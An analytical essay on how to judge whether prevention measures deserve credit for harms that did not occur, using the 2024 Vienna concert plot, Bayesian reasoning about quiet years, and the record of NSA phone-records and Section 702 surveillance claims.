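# Foiled plots and wars that never happened as evidence that prevention works

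## What must be true for a measure to deserve credit when nothing happened?

Successful prevention leaves little to observe. Governments, armies and companies spend heavily on prevention, and they often defend the spending by pointing to a non-event, a harm that people expected or feared but that did not occur. An intelligence agency may count foiled plots, and an AI company may say that its safeguards kept criminals from misusing its models. Because people see only that the harm did not occur, they may credit a measure that did nothing or dismiss one that worked.

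### One claim, four parts

On 7 August 2024 Austrian police arrested a 19-year-old man, Beran A., on suspicion of planning to attack fans at Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, which were due to begin the next day. Later that month David Cohen, then deputy director of the CIA, said the Austrians could make their arrests because US agencies had told them what the group was planning. He said the plotters wanted to kill "a huge number", "tens of thousands", and "were quite advanced in this", as the German broadcaster DW reported in *CIA* (2024).

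Cohen's claim has four parts: there was a threat, it would have caused harm if left alone, the measure stopped it, and nothing else would have. A measure deserves full credit only if all four are true, and in the Vienna case the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the threat. According to a resolution of Austria's National Security Council (*Beschluss des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates vom 13. August 2024*), Beran A. at first confessed that he wanted to murder as many unbelievers as possible, but later withdrew the confession. At his trial in April 2026 he pleaded guilty over the concert plot. A month later the court convicted him and sentenced him to 15 years (Jenne 2026, *Suspect in plot to attack Taylor Swift's Vienna concert convicted and sentenced*, Associated Press). The length of the sentence is weak evidence of how close the attack came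 to happening, because it also covers other crimes, including contributing to an attempted murder in Mecca.

It is much less clear whether he would have killed anyone in Vienna. He told the court that he had no clear plan yet, that he had failed to make a bomb and that he was "afraid to die", according to Zappei (2026), in *Man pleads guilty to plotting attack on Taylor Swift concert*. Five months before his arrest, he had flown to Dubai and bought two knives to stab a policeman or soldier, then had a panic attack and gave up. A defendant has reason to make himself sound harmless, but the German technology site heise online, in *Austria's interior minister wants to spy on messengers*, also doubted that he could have built an effective device. However, police found bomb-making materials in his home, and he would not have needed a bomb to attack people with a knife. Jenne describes allegations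 that the Dubai trip was part of a plan by him and two friends for simultaneous attacks in the Emirates, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Only the friend in Saudi Arabia went through with it, stabbing a security officer and wounding four other people. One attack out of three plans is a tiny sample, but it suggests that harm in Vienna was a serious possibility, though far from certain. Cohen's "tens of thousands" looks more like the size of the crowd than a plausible death toll. The suicide bombing at Ariana Grande's concert in Manchester in 2017, with a working bomb, killed 22.

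It is hard to dispute that the arrest stopped whatever was under way, but it is less clear which measure deserves the credit. The first tip reached Austrian military intelligence in July from a foreign service, which had not decrypted any messages to get it, as far as heise online could establish. Austrian law at the time did not let the domestic service monitor messaging apps. In 2025 the lower house of parliament passed a bill to allow such monitoring in limited cases, and Reuters cited the Swift plot as an example of Austria's dependence on foreign tip-offs. Vienna.at reported that monitoring could have led investigators to the suspect sooner, and perhaps it could have. But the police foiled this plot without that power, so the case directly supports sharing intelligence with allies. It supports domestic monitoring only if one also argues that the next tip might come late or not at all.

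Claims of prevention often shift in this way from one measure to a neighbouring one, and epidemiologists guard against this by stating what a measure is compared with. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two stated actions, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no meaning until someone names the alternative. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Likewise, the claim that "intelligence stopped the attack" needs a stated alternative, such as no foreign tip, a tip a week later, or ordinary policing and bag searches at the stadium.

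### What else would have stopped it

Officials leave out the fourth part of the claim more often than the others. It has some support in the Vienna case, where the Nationaler Sicherheitsrat noted that Beran A. had probably not come to the attention of the domestic authorities before the foreign tip. Without the tip, the stadium's guards or an alarmed friend or relative might still have stopped him, or he might have lost his nerve, as he had once already.

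Weighing those alternatives means asking the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the measure. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, states the usual test, that one event counterfactually depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. He also shows that this test can conflict with ordinary judgement. An assassin poisons a man's coffee, while an accomplice stands ready to do it if the assassin does not. The assassin plainly kills the man, yet the man would have died anyway. Prevention has the same structure when an intelligence service catches a plotter whom a guard at the gate would otherwise have caught.

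Talbert (2012) argues in *Praise and Prevention* that a person can prevent an outcome, and deserve praise for it, even if that outcome had no chance of occurring. In his basketball examples, a player who blocks a shot that Superman would otherwise have caught does prevent a basket. But if a permanent force field already sealed the hoop, the player only kept the ball from hitting the force field. By that reasoning, the Austrian police prevented an attack even if the stadium guards would have stopped it an hour later, but not if Beran A. would never have left the house.

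This may be the right way to give praise, but it is a poor way to decide what to fund, since in both of Talbert's cases the score would have been the same without the player. A parliament deciding whether to renew a programme needs to know what it supplied that no other available source or method would have supplied in time. Measured in attacks averted, that contribution is usually a fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that Beran A. had a one-in-three chance of carrying out an attack if nobody stopped him, and that without the tip, other safeguards had an even chance of catching him first. The tip then averted one sixth of an attack in expectation. For an attack on a crowd, that is a large benefit, but it is a weaker claim than "we stopped a massacre".

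### Plots with names and wars without them

All of this reasoning drew on concrete facts: a suspect, a flat, a trip to Dubai and a trial. The philosopher Phil Dowe's definition of prevention also requires something concrete, a process already under way. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, he says that A prevented B if A occurred and B did not, A interacted with that process, and the process would have caused B had A not occurred. In one of his examples, blowing up the terrorists' van before they can attack London, the process is the terrorists setting out to carry out their plan.

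A named non-event is one where investigators can identify such a process. They can then check the claim case by case, asking how far the plotters had got, who found them and who else was looking. When the US National Security Agency said in 2013 that its surveillance had helped to stop 54 plots, outsiders could at least ask to see the list. With an unnamed non-event, investigators have no such process to examine. If nuclear weapons kept the great powers from a third world war after 1945, they did so largely by keeping governments from ever starting to plan one. Dowe offers his conditions as sufficient for prevention and accepts that there are other kinds, so the missing process does not refute the claim that nuclear weapons prevented a war.

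Some measures, such as a surveillance programme that the public knows about, can foil some plots and deter others. An audit of the named plots will miss the deterred ones, so a bad result should reduce the programme's credit but not eliminate it. The same gap tempts officials whose named cases have been discredited to cite unnamed ones, which no one can check.

### Ten quiet years

When no specific averted event can be named, the main evidence is how long the quiet has lasted. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rate, which is how often the harm would occur in a given period without the measure. The likelihood ratio expresses this strength as how much more probable the observed record is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to give the revised odds.

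Take a country that adopts a security measure and then goes ten years without an attack. Suppose that the base rate is 2% a year and that the measure, if it works, cuts this to 0.5%. Treating the years as independent, the chance of ten quiet ones is the chance of a single quiet year raised to the tenth power:

- if the measure works, 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951
- if it does not, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

The likelihood ratio is 0.951 / 0.817, or about 1.16 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the measure works at 54%. The measure in this example does cut the risk by three quarters, but a decade of peace is very weak evidence of that, because the decade would most likely have been peaceful anyway.

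Now suppose the base rate is 30% a year and a working measure cuts it to 5%. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 if the measure works and 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 if it does not, a ratio of about 21 to 1. If the measure initially had a 50% chance of being one that works, ten quiet years raise that to about 95%.

A defender of the measure would like to stop there. But the 21 depends on assuming that the country would otherwise have faced a 30% chance of attack every year, and the quiet decade is itself a reason to doubt that. The comparison needs a third hypothesis, on which the threat was small from the start. Give all three the same starting probability:

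| Hypothesis | Yearly chance of attack | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, working measure | 5% | 0.599 | 33% | 39% |
| High threat, useless measure | 30% | 0.028 | 33% | 2% |
| Low threat | 1% | 0.904 | 33% | 59% |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of ten quiet years divided by the sum of all three chances, 1.531. Ten quiet years nearly rule out a useless measure against a high threat, but they favour a low threat over a working measure by only about 1.5 to 1. Waiting longer doesn't help the case for the measure, because each further quiet year also favours the low threat. After twenty quiet years, the probability of a low threat would be about 69%.

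A defender of the measure can strengthen the case with evidence about the threat that does not come from the quiet years, such as attacks before the measure began or in similar countries that never adopted it. Suppose such evidence had made the low threat only a tenth as probable at the outset as each of the other two hypotheses. The same ten quiet years would then put the probability at about 83% for the working measure, 4% for the useless one and 13% for the low threat. Nearly all of the rise from 39% to 83% comes from what people knew about the danger beforehand.

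### What the sceptic may conclude

For any fixed level of threat, a quiet decade is more probable if the measure works than if it does not. The quiet is therefore never direct evidence against the measure, and the 59% does not show that the measure was needless. A sceptic has to argue that the base rate was low, and needs independent evidence for that, just as a defender needs independent evidence for a higher rate. Without it, the sceptic may be taking the measure's success as proof that the danger was never serious. Disaster researchers call this illusion the preparedness paradox.

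The sceptic also has to say what would happen if the country dropped the measure. This calculation keeps the equal starting odds and assumes, in the sceptic's favour, that the measure makes no difference if the threat is low. If the country keeps the measure, the chance of an attack in the eleventh year is about 3%, averaged over the three hypotheses. If the country drops it, the chance is about 13%, because there is still a 39% probability that the measure was holding a 30% yearly risk down to 5%. Whether that ten-point difference justifies the measure depends on how much it costs, how much it restricts liberty, and how bad an attack would be. A government could reasonably keep a measure that costs little and barely restricts liberty, even if it believed that the threat was probably small all along.

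## Did NSA surveillance stop 54 terrorist plots?

In June 2013 the *Guardian* revealed two secret programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA), using documents that NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. These showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it was collecting the emails and calls of foreigners abroad. Officials defended both programmes by pointing to attacks that had not happened, and within weeks they had settled on 54 as the number. Each was a specific case with files that people with security clearance could check.

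### From "contributed" to "thwarted"

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, mostly worded his claims carefully. On 12 June he told a Senate committee that surveillance had disrupted, or helped to disrupt, "dozens of terrorist events", according to *NSA Chief Urges Public Debate of Terrorist Surveillance*, a story from the US military's media service, DVIDS. Six days later he told the House Intelligence Committee that the programmes had supplied "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events", in which "leads", "help" and "potential" are all hedges.

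News reports dropped the hedges the same day. Dozier (2013), in *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled*, reported for the Associated Press that, according to Alexander, the programmes had "foiled some 50 terrorist plots worldwide". The Pentagon's own news service ran a story by Simeone (2013), *NSA Chief*, under the headline "Surveillance Stopped More Than 50 Terror Plots". No list of cases could test the much broader claim, which Simeone also quotes from the same testimony, that the country's relative safety since 2001 was "a direct result" of the intelligence agencies' quiet work.

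Alexander gave the exact figure later in June, in a speech in Baltimore. He said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in 54 cases and helped to disrupt a plot in many of them. DVIDS's *Leaks Damage National Security, NSA Director Says* gives his breakdown. Forty-two cases involved plots and twelve involved material support, meaning money or other help for a terrorist group. Fifty led to arrests or detentions. Thirteen had "a homeland nexus", meaning some connection to the United States, while 25 occurred in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa.

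The House Intelligence Committee repeated his figures in *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection* (2013), but it called the cases "attacks" and described the thirteen with a US connection as "13 plots in the U.S." One of the document's four examples is Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to Somalia but had not planned an attack.

Alexander was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. At a security conference in Las Vegas in July he spoke of "54 different terrorist-related activities", but a slide in his presentation read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". The news organisation ProPublica (2013) also cites a letter to NSA staff in which he and his deputy apparently credited the agency with helping to keep America and its allies safe from "54 terrorist plots". ProPublica's companion graphic, *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread*, lists at least six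 members of Congress, three television networks and the *New York Times* as having repeated some version of the stronger claim. President Obama did too. On CBS, the interviewer Bob Schieffer raised the total to 56 and asked a critic of the NSA what could be wrong with a programme that had stopped so many attacks.

Merging two programmes into one number did more damage than the stronger verbs, because Congress had to decide on the phone records separately. In July the House narrowly defeated an amendment to bar their bulk collection. Representative Joe Heck defended his side by saying that Section 215 alone had "thwarted 54 terrorist plots against the US (and counting)". A colleague, James Lankford, told constituents much the same in August. Yet Alexander had claimed that phone records contributed to only 12 cases, all among the 13 with a US connection, and had credited Section 702 with the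 initial tip in about half of the 54. The figure of 54 was therefore more than four times the number of cases in which the NSA had even used the phone records.

Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, read the classified list and said at a hearing on 31 July that it "does not reflect dozens or even several terrorist plots" that Section 215 had helped to stop, as quoted in The World's *Senate committee questions NSA bulk surveillance and FISA court* (2016). On 2 October he asked Alexander to agree that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Alexander answered "Yes" and did not elaborate. He had already given the same breakdown in Baltimore, but it sounded like an admission after other people had spent three months repeating the claim about 54 plots.

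### The four public cases

The NSA declassified details of four of the 54 cases. An agency facing criticism has good reason to publish its best examples, so these four probably make the programmes look better than the other fifty would. Much of what the public knows about the role of phone records in the four cases comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, and its members had access to classified material.

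The plot to bomb the New York subway came closest to an attack. On 6 and 7 September 2009 the NSA, which was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, intercepted urgent emails from someone in the United States asking how to mix explosives. The FBI used a national security letter, a form of subpoena that needs no judge's approval, to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him on his drive to New York and questioned an imam about him. The imam told Zazi, who abandoned the plan and flew home on 12 September. The FBI arrested him a week later.

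Intercepted email therefore started the investigation, and the plot ended because the plotters found out that agents were watching them. Phone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number for Adis Medunjanin, a conspirator whom the FBI had already identified by other means. The bureau did not arrest him until January 2010, so it made little difference how quickly the number arrived. This was a real foiled plot, and NSA surveillance did find it, but the credit belongs to the monitoring of the courier's email. (ProPublica cites an Associated Press examination that found the FBI could have monitored such an account under older laws, which is a dispute about Section 702.)

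In the Chicago case, the FBI arrested David Coleman Headley in October 2009 over a plan to attack a Danish newspaper that had published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. He had also helped organise the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. ProPublica traced the lead to a tip from British intelligence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board does not name the source but agrees that law enforcement identified Headley without phone records. The NSA later searched its database and sent the FBI some numbers, all of which matched calls the FBI had found independently.

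Operation Wi-Fi, also in 2009, began when the NSA was monitoring an extremist in Yemen online and noticed his contact with an unknown person in Kansas City. The FBI identified the person as Khalid Ouazzani and found that he was in touch with others in the earliest stages of planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA searched the phone records only after this, and again it found numbers the FBI had obtained by other means. The Board says the men were convicted for their roles in the "nascent plot", but ProPublica found that prosecutors had charged nobody with planning an attack. Ouazzani pleaded guilty to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiring to support al-Qaeda. The contact in Yemen had reportedly torn up the group's report on its target.

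That leaves Moalin, a cab driver who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a Somali phone number it associated with the group, and its records showed an indirect link between that number and one in San Diego. The FBI noticed that the San Diego number had already come up in its own investigations. It identified the user as Moalin and reopened an investigation of him from some years earlier, which it had dropped for lack of information. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of supporting al-Shabaab.

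Here the phone records did prompt an FBI investigation. The Board calls the NSA's report the "catalyst" but doubts that it was indispensable. FBI agents might well have noticed on their own that the same number appeared in several of their inquiries. The NSA had also started from a single known number in Somalia, and Senator Ron Wyden argued that a court order would have been enough to get the relevant records. That argument is a little too simple, because the link was indirect and investigators would have had to trace it through another number. The Board accepts that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to find it. But speed did not matter here, since two months passed between the NSA's tip and the FBI's wiretap on Moalin's phone, according to *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study by the Washington think tank New America.

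### Grading a contribution

"Contributed to our understanding" could mean that surveillance uncovered an unknown plot or that it supplied a phone number the FBI already had. To distinguish between these, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the twelve of the 54 cases in which the NSA had used phone records. For each, it asked what the records had accomplished and whether investigators could have achieved a similar result by more targeted means. It was looking for the programme's unique contribution, in the sense used for the Vienna plot.

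The Board was in a good position to find such a case. Its members received classified briefings and documents and asked the agencies follow-up questions. Before publication, they gave the agencies a draft of the effectiveness analysis, without the conclusions, so that officials could correct errors and fill gaps. The NSA therefore had several chances to present a better case if it had one.

The Board also stated its alternative, which was that investigators would ask phone companies for particular records, using a subpoena or a national security letter. Bulk collection had real advantages over that:

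- **Speed.** NSA analysts could search a number almost instantly once they had approval, whereas a request to a company could take days or longer.
- **Historical depth.** The NSA kept five years of records. Regulations required companies to keep only eighteen months.
- **Breadth.** A request to a company normally produced only the numbers in direct contact with the suspect's, which analysts call the first "hop". The NSA could go on to the contacts of those contacts, and then one hop further. If each number has 75 contacts, the first hop yields 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 400,000.

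The Board described what only bulk collection could do, then looked for cases in which any of those capabilities had mattered. It sorted the possible benefits into seven kinds and counted how often each had occurred.

| Kind of value | Cases | What the Board found |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts ("negative reporting") | 5 | Helped investigators to direct their resources |
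| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 | In nearly every case, the FBI had the information from other sources |
| Sorting urgent leads ("triaging") | 4 | None helped to disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | Moalin, who was not planning an attack |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

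The counts add up to more than twelve because one case could show several kinds of value. The Board said it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation".

The table also casts doubt on the "13 plots in the U.S." Alexander had said that phone records contributed to 12 of the 13 cases with a US connection, and the Board found 12 uses of phone records in the entire list of 54. If both counts are right, they must refer to the same 12 cases. But in five of those, the records showed that a foreign plot had no US connection, so several of the 13 seem to have been foreign plots that investigators had checked for an American link without finding one. Excluding those five and Moalin's fundraising leaves at most seven that could be called plots in the U.S.

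The Board placed the burden of proof on the government, so it did not have to prove that the programme was useless. It took this rule from the 9/11 Commission, which had recommended that the executive keep a power only if it could show that the power "actually materially enhances security". The Board required stronger evidence for greater intrusions on privacy. It wrote that the government's evidence might have justified keeping the programme on the chance of some future benefit if its effects on privacy had been minor. But phone records can reveal a call to a suicide hotline or a journalist's sources, and this programme covered nearly everyone in the country. The Board voted three to two to recommend ending it.

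That rule settles what to do when the evidence is thin, as it often is with prevention, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Someone who cared less about privacy, or feared terrorism more, could accept all the Board's findings about the twelve cases and still want to keep the programme.

### The dissenters' test

The two members who voted against ending the programme, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had measured the wrong thing. Cook wrote that a tool has value if it helps investigators sort leads, check intelligence from other sources or simply gain "peace of mind". Brand gave an example at a February 2014 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). She said that if officials learn of a plot abroad and can establish that it has no American branch, they might not have to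 ground every aircraft in the United States.

In Brand's example, the phone records prevent an overreaction, the grounding of aircraft. She is right that this is a real benefit, but nobody sees a grounding that never happens, so a count of foiled plots will always miss it. This benefit is also the best claim a complete database has to a unique contribution, because one needs all the records to be sure that a call never took place.

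The majority replied that it had counted this benefit, in five cases, and judged it too small to justify collecting the records. David Medine, the Board's chairman, told a House committee that the report questions whether Americans should accept the routine collection of all their phone records because it helps in cases where there is no threat to the country (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Board's public report discusses individually the four cases that the NSA had declassified, but not these five, so readers cannot tell whether a few targeted requests would have given the same reassurance.

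A stronger reply came up at the Senate hearing. Press reports had just suggested that the NSA was collecting only about 30% of call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. Medine would not confirm the figure in public. If it was right, an empty search was much less reassuring than it seemed. Suppose a suspect abroad had made one call to a US number. A complete database would contain the call, but a database with 30% of all calls would miss it 70% of the time. An empty search would then favour there having been no call by a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.7, or only about 1.4 to 1. Officials should not leave aircraft flying because of such weak evidence. Brand agreed that a permanent gap of this size would make the programme less valuable.

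She also argued that the programme's main benefit was that the records would be available immediately when the next large plot came, and that it made little sense to judge such a tool by whether it had already stopped an attack. Some officials had compared the programme to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy.

A simple calculation supports this argument more than the majority did. The Board looked back over about seven years. If the programme had a 10% chance each year of supplying the decisive lead against an attack, the probability of seven years without such a lead would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so a programme that is decisive about once a decade could easily have an empty record. If the chance were 50% a year, the probability would be below 1%. The record therefore nearly rules out that the programme was often decisive, but it is only weak evidence against its being decisive on rare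 occasions. Preventing a single attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 would outweigh many years without a decisive lead.

The majority's best answer was that the programme gave no advance notice of three plots: the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. A lack of warnings may not indicate a fault when there are no plots to detect, but missing three is a reason to doubt the programme. Counting the Christmas Day case is perhaps unfair, since the bomber boarded his flight in Amsterdam and American phone records were an unlikely way to find him. The other two plotters lived in the United States and had contacts with militants abroad, which was the pattern the programme was meant to detect.

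The two sides also disagreed about whether the phone records could have prevented 9/11. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, made calls from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to them without knowing where he was calling from. Brand thought the phone records could have been "instrumental" in preventing the attacks, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote that they "would likely have prevented 9/11". The majority answered that the NSA already had the safe house's number and could have asked American companies which of their customers had called it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but it didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The phone records would have prevented the attacks only if agencies that had failed to act on one good lead had acted on another. That could have happened, but Morell's claim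 that it was likely is much stronger.

The Board was less divided over the evidence than its vote suggests. Cook agreed that the government had failed to show that the programme, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy, and both dissenters joined the majority in recommending immediate restrictions. Cook also urged the agencies to develop better measures of what their programmes achieved than a count of thwarted attacks.

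### What court records can show

Researchers at New America tried to answer the same question without secret files. They collected the cases of 225 people whom the US authorities had linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology and charged with terrorism since 9/11, and looked for what had started each investigation. Phone records appeared to have helped start at most 1.8% of the cases, or four people, which is also the number of men convicted in the Moalin case. Section 702 surveillance played a role in 4.4%, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3%. The three figures add up to 7.5%, or about 17 people. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations had started most of the other investigations.

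Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security website Lawfare, called the study "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (Wittes 2014). The NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, and its ideal operation would disrupt something overseas and never reach an American court. When one of its tips does lead to a prosecution, the government usually builds the case on evidence that the FBI gathered afterwards and keeps the tip secret. Wittes also objected to counting only how cases began. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, it would have been useful to know whether the bombers had been phoning anyone abroad, even though the police already knew who they were. Also, 24 of the 105 incidents in the database took place before 2006, when the NSA began collecting phone records under Section 215.

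Most of this is right. For 62 of the study's 225 people, the researchers could not establish what had started the investigation. If the NSA had been responsible for all 62, its share would rise from 7.5% to about 35%. Secret tips may also have contributed to some of the other cases. By Alexander's count, 41 of the 54 cases were outside the United States, and a database of people charged in American courts would miss most of them. The 7.5% covers only the contributions that became public, so it is a poor guide to the value of NSA surveillance as a whole.

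The objections are much weaker against the 1.8% figure. The phone-records programme existed to find links to people inside the United States, so American cases are a reasonable place to look for its successes. The Board had also read the secret files and counted help at any stage of an investigation. Its report, published by coincidence on the same day as Wittes's critique, reached nearly the same result on phone records as New America had, down to the single case. The two reviews had different limitations, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

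### After bulk collection

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those of a number that a court had approved and of any number in contact with it. The NSA still collected 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a report released in 2020 by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers.

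This time the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could compare costs with results. It found that the programme cost more than $100 million over three years and kept returning faulty data even after the NSA had tried to fix the errors. The agency produced 15 intelligence reports from the programme, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that after one of the two, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other concerned a phone number that the authorities already knew, and led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme therefore cost roughly $7 million for each report and at least $50 million for each one that gave the FBI new information.

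The number of reports is only a proxy for the programme's value, and one good report could in principle be worth the whole $100 million. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also attributes part of the low yield to changes in technology since the original programme began, so these figures do not directly show how useful bulk collection was ten years earlier. Still, as the Board had also found in 2014, the FBI was mostly receiving information it already had. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

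In September 2020, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on Moalin's appeal that the bulk collection of phone records had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional. It still upheld the four convictions because the judges had read the classified file and were satisfied that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at the trial. They added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the classified record. A tip can prompt an investigation without legally being the source of the evidence used to convict someone, so the ruling does not flatly contradict the Board's description of the NSA's report as a catalyst. But it casts doubt on officials' public account of the only one of the 54 cases in which the NSA had publicly identified its surveillance as playing the dominant role.

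## How did later claims for Section 702 surveillance and CIA interrogation stand up?

The list of 54 cases provided little support for the phone-records programme but fairly good support for Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on Section 702 in July 2014, six months after its report on phone records, and most of the counterterrorism cases it reviewed came from the same list. In about thirty cases, Section 702 information was the "initial catalyst" that revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. In about twenty more, it supported an existing investigation. The cases involved, by a rough count, well over a hundred arrests. About forty of the cases took place entirely abroad, and about fifteen had some connection to the United States.

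The design of the two programmes explains much of the difference. The NSA collected nearly all phone records and then searched them for suspects. Under Section 702, its analysts start with a particular foreigner they already have some reason to watch, then read that person's messages. The Board thought it "perhaps unsurprising" that this produced a great deal of useful information.

The 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway is the best public case for Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that without the tip from Najibullah Zazi's emails to an al-Qaeda courier, the plot "might have succeeded". It is unclear whether the NSA could have read the courier's email without Section 702. Under the ordinary procedure of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government must show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its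 agent. The Board accepted that this procedure might have worked in some cases, but defended Section 702 mainly because of the scale and delay involved. The NSA had 89,138 targets in 2013 and could not have taken nearly so many to court individually, so it would have had to guess in advance which couriers mattered.

This is a reasonable argument, but it concerns the programme as a whole. The Board had published a case-by-case test of the alternatives for phone records, but it did not publish one for this programme. The thirty "catalyst" cases are discoveries, and some were less alarming than Zazi's. They presumably include the Kansas City man whose associates had considered bombing the New York Stock Exchange, a plan that this second report describes as abandoned at an early stage.

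### Agreement on collection, dispute over searches

When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA collects that message too. Officials can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address. According to Lawfare, they can largely do this without a warrant if they are looking for foreign intelligence. By 2023 these searches, which officials call US person queries, were the main subject of dispute.

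The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five members of the Board agreed that year that Section 702 was valuable. Two members refused to sign the Board's report, whose most important recommendation was that the FBI and other agencies should have to show a court probable cause before checking an American's name against the database.

The evidence for the searches was much weaker than the evidence for the collection. In its 2023 report, the Board wrote that the FBI "struggled" to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations, according to passages compiled by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. The government could not identify a single prosecution that had arisen from such a search. A useful criminal investigation would normally lead to a prosecution, so Benjamin Wittes's objection to New America's study, that good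 intelligence often never reaches a courtroom, is weak here. It is stronger for searches with other purposes. In the same report, the Board saw value in searching for the names of possible victims so that the FBI could warn people whom foreign hackers had attacked.

### The 2026 staff report

Congress had to decide on Section 702 again in April 2026. On 2 April the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which concluded that the country "is safer with it than without it". By then the Board had one member, Beth Williams, one of the two who had refused to sign in 2023. President Trump had dismissed the three Democrats in January 2025. According to a footnote in the report, a full Board had approved the project in December 2024, but no Board with a quorum had voted on the result. A critic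 in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called the dismissals illegal.

The missing quorum is a better reason to doubt the report's conclusions about searches for Americans than its conclusion that the programme is valuable. Boards with Democratic majorities had found the programme valuable in 2014 and 2023, so it is not surprising that the staff did too. But the members had split over the searches, and the only member left came from the losing side.

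The staff received briefings from six agencies and departments and a large amount of classified material, and a longer classified version went to Congress. The published version gives thirteen specific examples of what the programme has achieved since 2023. According to its footnotes, seven came from "vignettes" that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplied six weeks before publication, four from a public FBI web page, and two from letters or messages from the FBI. All thirteen therefore came from agencies that wanted the law renewed. The staff may well have checked them against classified files, but the published version does not describe any such check.

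One vignette concerns "a high-profile concert in Europe". Section 702 information helped to uncover a plan by people inspired by Islamic State, and foreign police identified, watched and arrested the plotters, "preventing a mass casualty attack". The report names neither the city nor the performer, but the description fits the plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna. If so, the vignette is evidence that an American programme supplied the tip on which the Austrian police acted. But it gives no information about how likely the plotters were to go through with an attack, or whether anyone else might have stopped them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says that it saw examples in which the programme provided "unique value", but the published text doesn't discuss another way of getting the information in any of the thirteen cases.

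Supporters most often point out that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information in 2025, up from 59% in 2024. This is a proxy measure, because an article counts whether the information was central or a passing detail, and the percentage could be the same whether the programme averted ten attacks that year or none. It does show that the analysts who write the brief find the material useful. How much they would lose without it depends on how much they could get from other sources. The 2014 report noted that surveillance carried out abroad under a separate executive order can sometimes capture the same communications.

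The CIA's figures appear closer to measuring results. A report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, testified in March 2025 that Section 702 information "was responsible for" 70% of the CIA's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90% of its successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. Two pages later, the report describes the programme as "providing information supporting" that 90%, which is a different claim because information can support an interdiction that would have happened without it.

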